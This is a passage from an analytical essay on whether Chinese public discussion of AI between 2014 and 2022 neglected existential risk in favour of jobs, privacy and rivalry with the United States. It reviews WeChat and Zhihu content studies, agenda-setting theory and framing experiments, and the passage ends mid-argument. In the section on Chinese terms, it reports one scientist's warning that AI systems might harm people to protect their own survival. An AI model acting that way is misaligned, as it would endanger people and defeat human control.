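# Job Loss, National Competition and Existential Risk in Chinese Public Discussion of AI, 2014–2022

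## The claim, the years it covers and the Chinese terms

Artificial intelligence became a prominent public subject in China in the second half of the 2010s. Newspapers, scholars, companies and internet users wrote about what it might do to work, private life and China's place in the world. Some also wrote about existential risk, the risk that humanity will be destroyed or permanently lose control over its future. A common view outside China is that, before 2023, Chinese discussion focused on unemployment, privacy and the race with the United States, and rarely covered extinction or loss of control, meaning AI systems that act in ways people can no longer correct or stop.

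The most careful version of the view is narrower. Matt Sheehan studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. In *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), he wrote that elite Chinese scientists began to voice concern around 2020, and that extreme risks stayed "on the margins" of technical and policy debate until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Carnegie Endowment (2025) dates the start a little earlier, to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. Both accounts cover scientists and officials, but not newspapers or internet users.

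Looser versions of the claim go further. Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024) argues against a belief abroad that China has no interest in AI ethics and risks. The Star's *Where are China’s AI doomers?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, starts from a KPMG survey in which 69% of people in China and 35% of Americans said the benefits of AI outweigh its risks, then tries to explain the result.

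Optimism of this kind is different from an absence of fear, though the two are often confused. A person can expect AI to do more good than harm and still think it might end badly for everyone. *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, which summarises work by the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI, describes a survey suggesting that the Chinese public and AI scholars see existential risks in human-level general AI and want it developed anyway. Plenty of other writing expressed neither hope nor fear. ChinAI's *Artificial Challenged Intelligence*, an issue of Jeffrey Ding's newsletter of translations from Chinese, counters the picture of "unbridled enthusiasm" by presenting a humour blogger with more than 30 million followers who made fun of AI's failures.

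### Five claims in one

The common view contains five statements, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the next.

1. Existential risk was a rare subject. "Rare" needs a count, and something to compare the count with. Sixth Tone points out that discrimination, privacy and employment dominated much of the discussion of AI risk in the United States and Europe too, so a low share in China might be nothing peculiar to China.

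2. Job loss and privacy were common subjects. For privacy there is early support: Soo (2018), in *The increasing use of artificial intelligence is stoking privacy concerns in China*, reported a survey in which 76.3% of respondents saw some forms of AI as a threat to theirs. But this is prompted concern, the worry people state when a survey puts the question to them. Salience, the attention a concern gets without anyone asking, may be much lower. For jobs the difficulty is one of dates. Sheehan, in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, writes that fear of displacement has "shot up" over the past two years, and he is writing in 2026. A steep recent rise is compatible with a fair amount of worry before 2023, though it is a reason not to read today's level back into 2018.

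3. Rivalry with the United States was a common subject. A lot of the talk about an AI race is American. In Future of Life Institute's *China’s AI Superpower Dream with Jeffrey Ding* (2019), a podcast interview, Ding put China at the centre of most race narratives in US policy circles, which leaves open how much Chinese writers and readers cared. CSIS's *Chinese Assessments of AI*, from another Washington think tank, does find Chinese authors who treat American leadership in AI as a tool of hegemony. It adds that such pessimism became more common after Washington began restricting AI chips, which is to say at the very end of the period or after it.

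4. The common subjects displaced the rare one. This is a claim about cause. It requires that extinction got less attention because jobs, privacy or rivalry got more, and two subjects can differ greatly in popularity without either having any effect on the other.

5. A particular cause explains the pattern. Here the proponents disagree among themselves. Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, stresses a state that suppresses dissent and a policy process run from the centre. The title of openDemocracy's *China’s AI optimism is rooted in the fear of falling behind* names a national anxiety instead. The New York Times article lists useful and mostly free products, official promotion, pride in competing with the United States and decades of rapid modernisation. It also suggests that officials may be silencing pessimists, and cites the censorship of posts about self-driving crashes.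 That example is concrete, but it concerns road accidents, and an official who deletes posts about a crash need not have any view about essays on superintelligence.

One of the statements can be true while another is false. Existential risk and job loss could both have been rare topics. Or censorship could have heavily shaped discussion of AI without affecting how often people mentioned extinction.

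### Who "the public" is

Researchers have used four quite different groups to stand for Chinese public opinion.

Party newspapers are the easiest sources to collect. *People's Daily* is the official paper of the Communist Party's Central Committee, and its website publishes the party's account of AI for a mass readership, so its articles are evidence of what the party wanted people to read.

WeChat is China's most popular social media platform, with over 1.2 billion monthly users in 2020. It hosts around 8.5 million public accounts, which people, companies, media outlets and agencies use to publish articles to subscribers. These articles range from short notes to pieces as long as an academic paper. *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China* (Mao and Shi‑Kupfer, 2021) classified 395 WeChat articles on AI ethics by who wrote them. Researchers in the field wrote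 47.1%, media outlets 18.2%, people or organisations in the technology industry 18%, and members of the general public 6.3%. The most prolific account belonged to Tencent Research Institute, an arm of the company that owns WeChat. Studies of this type therefore largely reflect the opinions of professionals.

Zhihu is a question-and-answer site, similar to Quora, where the answer with the most replies or likes goes to the top of the page. It had 220 million registered users as of 2019, most of them technology professionals, computer science students or other highly educated people. Mao and Shi‑Kupfer attribute 65.3% of the Zhihu posts they read to the general public. They apply that label to anyone who was anonymous or unverified, or whose profile had no informative description, so an AI engineer with a blank profile would count as a member of the general public. On both platforms, censors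 remove material and commentators, some of them paid, try to steer the conversation.

Survey respondents are the fourth group, and the only one whose members did not select themselves by writing about AI. The state broadcaster CCTV and Tencent Research, neither of which is disinterested, ran the privacy survey that Soo reported, which had 8,000 respondents. Concordia AI judged the surveys available by 2023 to be outdated, with few participants and often imprecise questions.

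### The dates

The period starts in 2014 because Mao and Shi‑Kupfer found no earlier posts when they searched WeChat and Zhihu for posts on AI ethics. They set no lower limit on the date, and the earliest results were from 24 November 2014 on WeChat and 28 November 2014 on Zhihu.

- 2014: The philosopher Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* in English. The book is about AI that surpasses people in every aspect of intelligence and the danger that it escapes human control. WeChat authors writing up to the end of 2020 cite it frequently.
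- 2016: AlphaGo, a Google program that plays the board game Go, beats the South Korean champion Lee Sedol, which draws wide attention to AI.
- May 2017: An upgraded AlphaGo beats Ke Jie, China's leading player, by three games to none.
- July 2017: The State Council, China's cabinet, issues the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan ("the 2017 plan"), which aims at world leadership in AI by 2030.
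- From 2018: The trade conflict between the United States and China widens into a dispute over technology.
- August 2021: China's legislature passes the Personal Information Protection Law.
- Late 2022: OpenAI, an American company, releases ChatGPT. Chinese technical and policy discussion of AI safety picks up quickly in the first half of 2023, so later material is poor evidence for what came before.

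### The Chinese words

The usual Chinese term for existential risk is *shengcun fengxian* (生存风险), literally "survival risk". Gittings (2025), in *Existential Risk*, found that it appears mostly in translations and summaries of foreign research, and that even these are infrequent. A review of Toby Ord's *The Precipice* in the *Economic Observer* in April 2022 was unusually long. The term also covers nuclear war, climate change and pandemics, which are Gittings's own subjects, so he could have missed AI papers that use it. Still, his finding fits how Tsinghua CISS, a security-studies centre in Beijing, treats "existential risks" as an American term that emphasises Silicon Valley's systems. A Chinese author could easily have the fear without using the term. In 2020, for example, Fang Binxing, who directs a network-security laboratory at Guangzhou University, warned that AI systems might harm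 people to defend their own "right to survive", and that disasters for humanity would follow.

Loss of control is *shikong* (失控), an everyday word that also describes a skidding car. Its opposite is *kekong* (可控, "controllable"). For years party leaders said that AI must be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". Judging by the context, Sheehan thinks they meant national security and China's own control over the technology, rather than the danger of runaway machines. *Anquan* (安全), translated here as "safe/secure", means both safety and security, and in an official document on AI it may refer to hacking or to politically sensitive content.

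Strong AI, *qiang rengong zhineng* (强人工智能), means AI at or above human level in all tasks. Chinese surveys use the term for both human-level AI and superintelligence, so it is unclear which one respondents had in mind when they answered questions about strong AI. Zhihu users who knew the technology often contrasted strong AI with the weak AI that existed at the time, and many of those who did believed people would be able to guide AI's future development.

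"AI threat theory", *rengong zhineng weixie lun* (人工智能威胁论), is the most misleading phrase for anyone counting articles because it doesn't specify what AI threatens. *Lun* means "theory" or "argument", as in "China threat theory", the label Chinese officials give to foreign warnings about China's rise. The question in the title of *人工智能是否会威胁人类，现两极观点* (2017), a piece in a Chinese science journal, is whether AI will threaten humanity. The piece opens with an op-ed by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who saw economic imbalance and a shift in global power as the real threats, and contrasts his argument with the earlier "threat theory" that AI would take people's jobs. A researcher who searched for "threat" and counted every result as being about extinction would misclassify both arguments.

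Studies of the same platform can produce very different results depending on the search words used. Zeng, Chan and Schäfer (2020), in *Contested Chinese Dreams of AI?*, collected 140,000 articles about AI in general, published between 2015 and 2018 on WeChat and the *People's Daily* website. They had expected WeChat to challenge the official account, but found that articles from both sources were mostly about economic potential and strongly positive, with little critical debate. Mao and Shi‑Kupfer searched WeChat for "AI ethics" and "AI morality". In their sample, 27.1% of articles stressed risks and only 7.1% judged AI generally beneficial, while most of the rest weighed both sides or gave no verdict. The search words probably explain most of the difference, since an author who puts "ethics" in an article about AI usually has some problem in mind. The two studies also cover different, though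 overlapping, years, and Mao and Shi‑Kupfer left out purely factual news reports, which also contributes to the difference.

Researchers can also search for statements about the danger itself. For *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) first searched for the Chinese for "general artificial intelligence" (通用人工智能), then added "existential risk" and "alignment" (对齐) from the results and searched again. They kept only statements that acknowledged extreme risks or threats to safety and security, mostly from senior academics and officials, including Fang's warning. This is a good way to prove that such warnings existed, but it cannot show how common they were, and Wasil and Durgin say their search was not systematic.

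## What it means for one concern to crowd out another

The claim that talk of unemployment crowded out talk of extinction is hard to test, because nobody can observe how much people would have discussed extinction if they had discussed unemployment less. Researchers have to infer this from article counts, polls or experiments, and even counting articles requires deciding what each one is about.

### Topic, opinion and frame

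A topic is the subject of an article, such as AI and employment. An opinion is the author's verdict, for instance that AI does more good than harm. A frame is a way of presenting the topic that selects some aspects of it and so suggests what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it morally and what to do about it. This definition comes from *Framing* (Entman, 1993), which gives the example of American foreign news during the Cold War. Journalists picked out certain civil wars as problems, blamed communist rebels, condemned atheistic aggression and recommended American support for the other side.

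Two articles about layoffs caused by AI can frame the same topic differently. One author might blame companies for cutting costs and want them to pay for retraining, while the other might present the layoffs as a loss China must accept to keep up with the United States and want faster automation. Both authors might still think AI is good on balance. Similarly, if an author argues that uncontrollable AI is coming and that China must therefore build it first, the topic is existential risk and the frame is national rivalry. A coder who can give each article only one label has to choose between existential risk and national rivalry, and the choice changes the count for both.

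Framing can change people's opinions even when the facts stay the same. Entman cites an experiment in which the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When one programme would save 200 people for certain, 72% preferred it to a gamble. When the researchers described the same outcome as 400 deaths, only 22% chose it.

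Frames can also leave subjects out. Before the Gulf War of 1991, American leaders argued about whether to attack Iraq at once or try sanctions first, and tacitly agreed not to raise negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. Negotiation stayed out of the news because the participants treated it as outside acceptable debate, not because a rival subject displaced it. Extinction could have been missing from Chinese articles about AI for a similar reason, without any competition from job loss.

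Entman also criticised researchers who add up positive and negative messages as if each had the same effect. Readers may remember one obscure sentence because it fits what they already believe, and overlook a point that the author repeats. A count of articles is therefore a better guide to what authors wrote than to what readers took from it.

### Absent, small or displaced

Suppose a researcher reads a sample of Chinese articles about AI and finds almost nothing about extinction. There are three possibilities:

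- Absent: nobody was writing about it.
- Present but small: a few people were, and no other subject was holding the number down.
- Displaced: more people would have written about it, but they wrote about something else instead.

Even the absence of a subject is hard to establish. If a random sample of 395 articles, the size of Mao and Shi‑Kupfer's WeChat sample, contained none on a subject, the true share could still be as high as about 0.75% (at 95% confidence). In a collection of 140,000 articles, the size of the one that Zeng, Chan and Schäfer gathered, that would be roughly 1,000. Displacement is harder still to establish, because it concerns articles that people would otherwise have written. A displaced subject may still appear in a few articles or in none, so the number of articles alone does not show whether displacement occurred.

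A subject can get little discussion simply because people dislike it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on mobilising the public over AI, reports a test of campaign messages on 1,063 respondents. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The paper's explanations include a reluctance to think about death and a poor intuitive grasp of exponential growth. If Chinese readers before 2023 reacted the same way, extinction would have been an unpopular subject even without any worry about jobs.

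### Is attention a fixed budget?

The best-known argument for displacement comes from research on agenda-setting, the process by which some issues become prominent and others don't. Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, argued that this process is zero-sum, so one issue can rise only if another falls. An American evening newscast had about 22 minutes for 12 to 15 stories, and the front page of the *New York Times* usually carried about eight. Technology might expand the supply of news, but Zhu thought the audience's time and mental capacity would remain limited. Even when surveys let people name as many important issues as they liked, the average respondent named no more than four or five.

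He added an idea from the sociologists Hilgartner and Bosk, who distinguished problems that affect a person directly from those that draw on "surplus compassion". People deal with their own problems first and may have little concern left for others. On this account, job loss attracts concern more easily than a danger that seems remote, although extinction would affect everybody.

Zhu put the theory into an equation. Let P be the share of the public that considers one issue the most important, and Q the share that names a competing issue. M is the amount of news about the main issue and N the amount about the competitor. With several competitors, each has its own Q and N:

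ΔP = b × Σ(M × Q) − c × Σ(N × P)

ΔP is the change in P from one period to the next, all the values on the right are from the previous period, and Σ sums over all the competing issues. The term with b represents recruitment, in which news about the main issue draws in people who were worried about something else. The term with c represents defection, in which news about other issues draws people away from the main one.

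He tested it on three American concerns between June 1990 and April 1991: the federal budget deficit, the Gulf conflict and the recession. For each week, he compared the number of stories on the *New York Times* front page and three television networks with the percentage of people who named each issue as the country's most important problem. The deficit and the Gulf did compete. News about the deficit drew people away from concern about the Gulf around the government shutdown of October 1990, and news about the Gulf did the reverse after Iraq invaded Kuwait and again as war approached.

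News about the deficit or the Gulf, by contrast, increased concern about the recession, which Zhu thought was probably because reporters speculated about the damage to the economy. Recession news seemed to take attention from the other two issues, but the effect was too uncertain to distinguish from chance. Of the six possible relationships, two were clearly competitive, two clearly went the other way and two were inconclusive. Zhu counted the inconclusive pair as support for his argument, which seems generous. He also estimated weekly opinion by drawing straight lines between only 16 polls, and he acknowledged that totals for the whole public cannot show that individuals switched from one worry to another.

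Later work has mostly favoured competition. Peng and Zhu (2022) still described the question as unsettled in *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence*, which examined the American public agenda from 1958 to 2020. They found that competition prevailed, according to *Peng and Zhu (2022) Unleashed an Agenda-setting Theory 3.0* (2022), a notice from CCR, the research centre that Zhu directs.

These studies treat all public issues as competing for the same attention. An article about AI and unemployment might replace one about AI and extinction, but it might also replace one about house prices. As AI became more prominent, all the worries about it could have grown together at the expense of unrelated subjects. Zhu was also describing a pluralist democracy, where interest groups push issues forward. Readers in China also have limited time, but the party has far more say there over what newspapers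 print, so coverage of a subject can grow or shrink on the party's instructions.

### The case for reinforcement

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, argues instead that explaining a new danger of something does not usually make its other dangers seem smaller, and if anything makes them seem larger. Someone who reads that machines will soon outperform every worker may well wonder what else they could do. Zhu's recession result fits this view, as does research he cited on AIDS, cancer and sexually transmitted diseases, in which coverage of one either had no effect on coverage of the others or increased it.

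Concerns about the same subject can still crowd each other out. Jang and Park, in *Redirecting the Focus of the Agenda*, studied Twitter, blogs and online news for four months after the Sewol ferry disaster in South Korea in 2014. Attention to the government and attention to the ferry's owner displaced each other, although both were blamed for the accident. Different views of the real danger of AI might displace each other in the same way, at least where writers feel they have to choose one.

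The essay concedes some exceptions, mainly in politics, where focus is limited and opponents can attack the weakest item on a list of worries and ignore the rest. It also quotes Arvind Narayanan, who once accepted that extinction talk was a distraction but has changed his mind. He distinguishes between effects on individual opinions and effects on the coalitions that lobby for policy, and thinks neither has occurred. His evidence on coalitions begins with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, so it is American and falls after the period covered here.

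### A falling share with a rising number

In a hypothetical example, Chinese outlets publish 1,000 articles about AI in one year, and 100 of them discuss existential risk. A few years later they publish 5,000, and 150 discuss it. The share has fallen from 10% to 3%, while the number of articles that discuss existential risk has grown by half.

Extinction's share of articles can fall without other concerns crowding it out. There are 350 fewer articles about extinction than the 500 there would be if it had kept its 10% share. But most of the additional articles might be product reviews and company results, by journalists who would never have written about extinction. The writers who cared about extinction are still active and are writing more than before.

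Shares also make subjects appear to compete, because they always add up to 100%. When one subject's share rises, at least one other must fall, even if no writer or reader has changed their mind. The one-label-per-article rule makes this worse, since an article mainly about jobs that also warns of loss of control counts only towards jobs.

The falling share might matter to a reader, though. Someone who reads ten randomly chosen AI articles a week would see one on existential risk roughly every three weeks instead of every week. Zhu's equation gives the same result in a simplified case. Suppose there are only two issues, everyone names one of them, and b equals c. P then settles at M/(M + N), the issue's share of the coverage. In the example, concern would fall from 10% to 3% despite the 50 extra articles. That follows only if attention is a fixed budget, which is the point in dispute. Real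 readers also choose what they read, and an enthusiast could find all 150 articles.

### What would show displacement

A fall in absolute attention would be better evidence of crowding out. If the number of articles about existential risk dropped from 100 to 60 just after articles about job loss surged, crowding out would be a plausible explanation. It would be more plausible if the same writers or public accounts had moved from one subject to the other, and if the surge had a cause unrelated to existential risk, such as a wave of factory layoffs. A researcher would still have to rule out that censors had deleted articles, or that interest had faded after an event like the AlphaGo matches.

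Researchers could avoid most of these problems with an experiment. They could randomly assign people to read about job loss, something unrelated or nothing, and then compare the groups' concern about extinction. Ratings from 1 to 10 would measure prompted concern without limiting the total, since a person can give every danger a 10. An open question such as "What worries you about AI?" would come closer to measuring salience, because people have to decide what to mention.

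### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

The most direct experiments on whether one AI concern crowds out another come from a Western dispute, where the complaint is the reverse of the claim about China. For instance, experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* worried that stories about superintelligence might distract people from pressing problems.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this complaint in three online experiments with 10,800 people. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans. They randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, about either the existential risks, the immediate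 risks or the benefits of AI. The control group read none. To keep the style uniform, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be, though not every study included all three questions. As one would expect, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3.

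For immediate harms the results were mixed:

| Effect of existential headlines on ratings of immediate harms | Earlier study | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (1–5) | +0.18 (Study 1) | +0.12, not significant after correction |
| Likelihood (1–10) | +0.36 (Study 2), not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact (1–10) | −0.42 (Study 2), just short of significance after correction | +0.11, not significant |

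The correction adjusts for the number of tests, because with the project's 69 preregistered hypotheses, a few results will look significant by luck. The only sign of distraction is the drop of 0.42 in Study 2, which did not reappear in the larger Study 3. In Study 1, the existential headlines even made AI seem more capable of causing immediate harm. Hoes and Gilardi concluded that there was no consistent evidence of distraction, which seems right for ratings taken soon after people read a handful of headlines.

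Even if news about extinction risk leaves concern about present harms intact, news about present harms may still reduce concern about extinction. A reader commenting on *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* makes this point and suggests why the effects might differ. Some ways of preventing extinction, such as halting development, would also reduce the smaller harms. But a person who considers job loss or bias the real problem may put money and talent into fixing that and be content for development to continue.

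The experiments could help show whether reading about immediate risks crowds out concern about existential ones. One group read only about immediate risks, and participants in every group rated existential risks too. The regressions in the article concern the existential headlines, but Hoes and Gilardi have made their data public, so anyone could estimate the effect of the immediate-risk headlines. The result would still describe Americans and Britons in 2024, after a year and a half of news about ChatGPT.

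### Does job-loss news feed fear of AI?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) provide Chinese evidence in *Framing Effects of AI Unemployment Information*, a preprint reporting seven experiments with a total of 1,907 participants recruited through Credamo, an online survey platform. In most of the experiments, everyone read the same fictional forecast that AI would replace 58% of human jobs by 2033. One group then saw a list of industries that would lose jobs, including logistics, manufacturing and education. Another saw the same list with a percentage for each industry, between 7% and 10%, adding up to 58%. This is framing in a narrower sense than Entman's, since neither version contains a claim about who is to blame or what to do.

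People who saw the percentages were less afraid. In Experiment 2, perceived AI threat averaged 4.86 on a seven-point scale with the plain list and 4.27 with the percentages, and the gap ranged from 0.39 to 0.64 across Experiments 2 to 7. It persisted in Experiment 4, even though the people who saw percentages read a slightly worse forecast of 59%. They rated the likelihood of AI unemployment at 57 out of 100, against 62 in the other group. Wu and colleagues think people add up the industries on a plain list as separate pieces of evidence but average the percentages, which makes the overall threat seem smaller. In Experiment 6, the group that saw percentages also supported AI research more.

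Wu and colleagues measured threat with ten questions about AI in general, including whether it directly threatens human safety and well-being in the long run. Participants who thought mass job loss less likely also tended to feel less threatened by AI, and this accounted for at least part of the framing effect. If worry about jobs crowded out other fears, one might expect these participants to feel more threatened. Instead, fear for jobs seems to add to a general fear of AI.

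The support for that is fairly weak. Every participant read about job loss, so the experiments cannot show whether such news raises or lowers fear compared with no news. The measure of threat combines different things, and the research behind it counts competition for economic resources as a threat, along with physical danger. Some of the effect may therefore be fear of unemployment, measured a second time as threat. None of the results isolates extinction or loss of control. The preprint is also from May 2024, and Wu and colleagues suspect that participants had already seen reports about ChatGPT.

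Even if job-loss news makes readers more afraid of AI in general, it could still take space from articles about extinction. An editor with room for one worrying story about AI may choose the one about layoffs every time.

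## What studies of Chinese texts counted

Two studies of Chinese writing about AI cover most of the years from 2014 to 2020. Zeng and colleagues used software to sort 140,000 articles about AI in general, while Mao and Shi‑Kupfer read 767 posts about AI ethics. Neither team set out to count warnings about extinction or loss of control, so the number of such warnings can only be estimated from categories designed for other purposes. There is much less evidence for 2021 and 2022.

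### Sorting 140,000 articles by computer

The articles from *People's Daily* and WeChat date from 2015 to 2018. Zeng and colleagues published their findings online in June 2020, but the journal didn't place them in an issue until 2022. Readers who see the later year in a citation may wrongly assume that the data run up to the release of ChatGPT.

Nobody can read 140,000 articles, so they used topic modelling, a way of finding groups of words that tend to turn up in the same texts. They worked in roughly four steps:

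1. They removed filler words, words that appeared in very few articles and words that appeared in a great many.
2. They picked a number of topics, k, and ran a method called Latent Dirichlet Allocation (LDA). It treats each topic as a list of words with probabilities and each article as a mixture of topics, then adjusts both until they fit the words in the articles as well as possible.
3. They repeated this for k from 10 to 80 in steps of ten, with seven settings for how evenly an article tends to spread across topics. That makes 56 combinations. For each k they kept the model with the most coherent topics, meaning those whose leading words most often belong together.
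4. They grouped related topics into frames, and labelled topics that reflected only general habits of language as "boilerplate".

The software might produce a list such as "financing, start-up, investor, valuation", and a person has to decide that the topic is business.

For each article, LDA gives every topic a share, θ, and the shares add up to 1. If topics 1, 2 and 9 all belong to the same frame, the frame's share of the article is their sum:

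θ(frame) = θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₉

A hypothetical article might be 50% about investment, 20% about industrial policy, 20% about hospitals and 10% about ethics. If the economic frame includes investment and industrial policy, its share of the article is 0.7. The frame's average share across all the articles measures its prominence. These frames are looser than Entman's because a list of business words shows only what an article is about.

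Technology companies and government agencies were the most prominent contributors on both platforms, which helps explain why WeChat focused as much on AI's economic potential as the party newspaper did. Anyone can open a public account, but if companies and agencies write many of the articles, the coverage will resemble press releases on either platform.

Zeng and colleagues could not calculate an average share for the socio-ethical frame in *People's Daily* because they found no prevalent topic that belonged to it. This is the closest their study comes to a finding about extinction. But the frame would also include privacy, bias and much of the worry about unemployment, so the result suggests that the newspaper did not regularly discuss these subjects either, at least as ethical problems.

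They measured tone separately, by dividing the number of positive words in an article by the number of negative words plus one (to avoid dividing by zero). An article with 40 positive words and 4 negative ones would score 8. The results were strongly positive, but the measure is crude. "Extinction" and "delay" would each count as one negative word. If the dictionary lists "powerful" or "advanced" as positive, even a warning about powerful and advanced machines could score as positive.

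These findings therefore only partly support the common view of Chinese discussion. Existential risk was not a leading subject, but critical debate of any kind was scarce, including debate about jobs and privacy. If another subject displaced extinction in these articles, it was most likely good news about the AI industry.

### Why a small theme can disappear

A topic model is good at showing what most of a collection is about, but it can miss subjects that few articles discuss. With 80 topics, the average topic accounts for 1.25% of the text, equivalent to 1,750 of the 140,000 articles. With 10 topics, the average is equivalent to 14,000 articles. The software can sometimes pick out a topic well below the average size. But if 300 articles, about 0.2% of the collection, discussed existential risk, the software would probably merge them into a larger topic with similar vocabulary, such as AlphaGo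 or science-fiction films.

Filtering might remove the words themselves before that. If the cut-off for rare words were 0.5% of articles, the software would exclude any word that appeared in fewer than 700 of them. *Shengcun fengxian*, the term for existential risk, could easily fall below that cut-off. The everyday word *shikong* ("out of control") might pass, but it would also appear in stories about cars.

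LDA can also obscure a concern raised only briefly in a long article. If an author described a company's new products for twenty paragraphs and then wondered in one whether people will stay in charge, LDA would assign most of the article to business and a small share to some other topic.

Sixth Tone's *How Does Chinese Media Write About AI?* reports that Chinese outlets have published dozens of investigations into how AI affects people's lives and work. There is enough critical reporting for researchers to study it, and *scrutinizing algorithms* (2024) examines how journalists produce such reporting under an authoritarian government. Many of these investigations probably came out after 2018. But even if the collection had included 50 of them, they would have made up less than 0.04% of it, and "little critical debate" would still have been a fair description of the whole.

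Irrelevant texts can also outnumber the texts on a small theme. For *Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Care*, researchers searched Weibo, a Chinese site similar to Twitter, for posts from 2017 that contained both an AI word and a medical word. They had to remove 2,000 of the 4,515 results by hand, mainly because Chinese users also type "AI" for *ai* (爱), which means love. Researchers with 140,000 articles can't check each one by hand.

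One way to look for smaller themes is to arrange posts in a hierarchy, with minor topics beneath popular ones. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for Twitter posts about AI ethics by combining neural networks with large language models. A simpler way would be to search the Chinese articles for specific phrases about extinction and loss of control, then read the results.

### Reading 767 posts by hand

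Mao and Shi‑Kupfer had a much smaller collection and could read all of it. They searched for "AI ethics" and "AI morality" and took everything up to 31 December 2020. On WeChat they found 1,173 posts and kept 395 after removing duplicates, advertisements for events and books, pieces without text, and plain news reports. On Zhihu they found 1,123 threads and kept 124, each with three answers, for a total of 372 posts. Both collections were limited to what the search engines Sogou and Baidu returned, and neither could include posts that censors had already deleted.

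For each post they recorded the reasons the author gave for hope or concern, up to a maximum of three. They then sorted the concerns into nine categories and discussed eight of them in their text:

| Concern | WeChat (%) | Zhihu (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility and legal liability | 18.1 | 4.1 |
| Privacy | 16.5 | 2.9 |
| Bias and discrimination | 16.1 | 4.7 |
| Humanity | 10.3 | 9.1 |
| Inequality and the digital divide | 8.7 | 9.4 |
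| Employment | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| Human autonomy | 7.4 | 9.4 |
| Systems nobody can understand ("black box") | 5.6 | 2.3 |
| Total of the eight | 90.7 | 53.6 |

On WeChat, where researchers, journalists and companies did most of the writing, concern for humanity was more frequent than concern for jobs, contrary to the common view. Concern about privacy was more frequent than either, which fits that view better. On Zhihu, concern for jobs was more frequent than concern for humanity, but privacy was among the least frequent concerns.

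On WeChat, concerns about humanity only slightly outnumber concerns about jobs. If the sample contained 500 concerns, about 52 would be about humanity and 40 about employment, so a dozen different coding decisions could close the gap. The differences between platforms are even less certain. Mao and Shi‑Kupfer first compared their coding on 20 posts from each platform and settled their disagreements, but they do not report how often they initially agreed. They then appear to have coded one platform each. If so, part of the contrast between WeChat and Zhihu could come from differences in how they applied the categories.

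The search words favour texts about broad questions. Nearly half of the WeChat articles (45.1%) and about two-thirds of the Zhihu answers (65.3%) discussed AI in the abstract, for example whether a machine can be moral or what makes humans special. Someone writing about such questions is more likely to discuss the fate of humanity than someone writing about a factory. Someone complaining about an office camera might write "facial recognition" without mentioning AI or ethics. Mao and Shi‑Kupfer acknowledge that they missed discussions of this kind, so their figures may understate everyday worries about privacy and work.

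The share of AI articles that dealt with the fate of humanity can't be reliably estimated by comparing the two studies' counts. The 1,173 WeChat search results equal about 0.8% of the 140,000 articles in the other study. If a tenth of those results did so, that would be less than one AI article in a thousand. The real share could be several times higher or lower, because the two collections cover different years, the larger one includes a newspaper, and Sogou may have returned only some of the matching posts. An author can also warn about runaway AI without using the word "ethics".

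### What "humanity" covers

The humanity category counts posts about two quite different fears together. One is that AI will surpass people in intelligence and ability and then threaten the human race. The other is that AI will make life less human by isolating people from one another, replacing their senses and activities, or taking the compassion out of nursing and teaching.

Mao and Shi‑Kupfer don't say how much of the concern for humanity was about extinction. On WeChat, extinction would have to make up more than 78% of that category to exceed the 8% for jobs. This seems unlikely, because people writing on WeChat discussed healthcare a good deal, and it was one of the fields in which the loss of human warmth came up. So concern about extinction was probably no more common than concern about jobs, even though concern for humanity as a whole was.

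Other categories, however, contain some fear of powerful AI. On Zhihu, concerns about autonomy often involved a conscious, strong AI that might manipulate people. On WeChat, they were mostly about doctors losing their skills and algorithms influencing users, with the Cambridge Analytica scandal as a frequent example. A count of concerns about loss of control would have to include some posts from the autonomy category and exclude some from the humanity category.

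Some writers expected machines to replace people and didn't mind. In 2014 a Zhihu user wrote that he wasn't afraid of AI, because the human body is too fragile for a civilisation to last 100,000 years or spread across light-years. He thought moving from carbon to silicon was the most likely way to survive. Mao and Shi‑Kupfer give this as an example of a neutral view. It concerns humanity's long-term survival as directly as any warning does, but a count of concerns would leave it out.

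### A puzzle in the Zhihu figures

More seriously, the Zhihu figures do not match what Mao and Shi‑Kupfer write about them. They call employment the second most frequent concern there, at 11.7%, but none of the other seven figures is higher. They also write that Zhihu users put more emphasis on society as a whole, "especially concerns for the future of humanity", and Mao's January 2022 summary of the study repeats this claim. Yet the Zhihu figure for humanity is only 9.1%, which is lower than the WeChat figure and lower than Zhihu's figures for jobs, inequality and autonomy.

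Mao and Shi‑Kupfer's percentages are presumably shares of all the concerns they recorded, although they sometimes write "of the articles" instead of "of the concerns". The percentages cannot be shares of articles or posts. Responsibility has 18.1% on WeChat, but 71 of the 395 articles would be 18.0% and 72 would be 18.2%. Employment has 11.7% on Zhihu, but 43 of the 372 posts would be 11.6% and 44 would be 11.8%.

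If so, the nine categories should add up to roughly 100%. That leaves an unremarkable 9% or so for the ninth category on WeChat, but about 46% on Zhihu, which could be explained in two ways.

The ninth category might have been by far the largest on Zhihu, which would make employment second, as Mao and Shi‑Kupfer say. But they say their discussion covers the most frequent concerns, and it would be odd to leave out one that accounted for nearly half.

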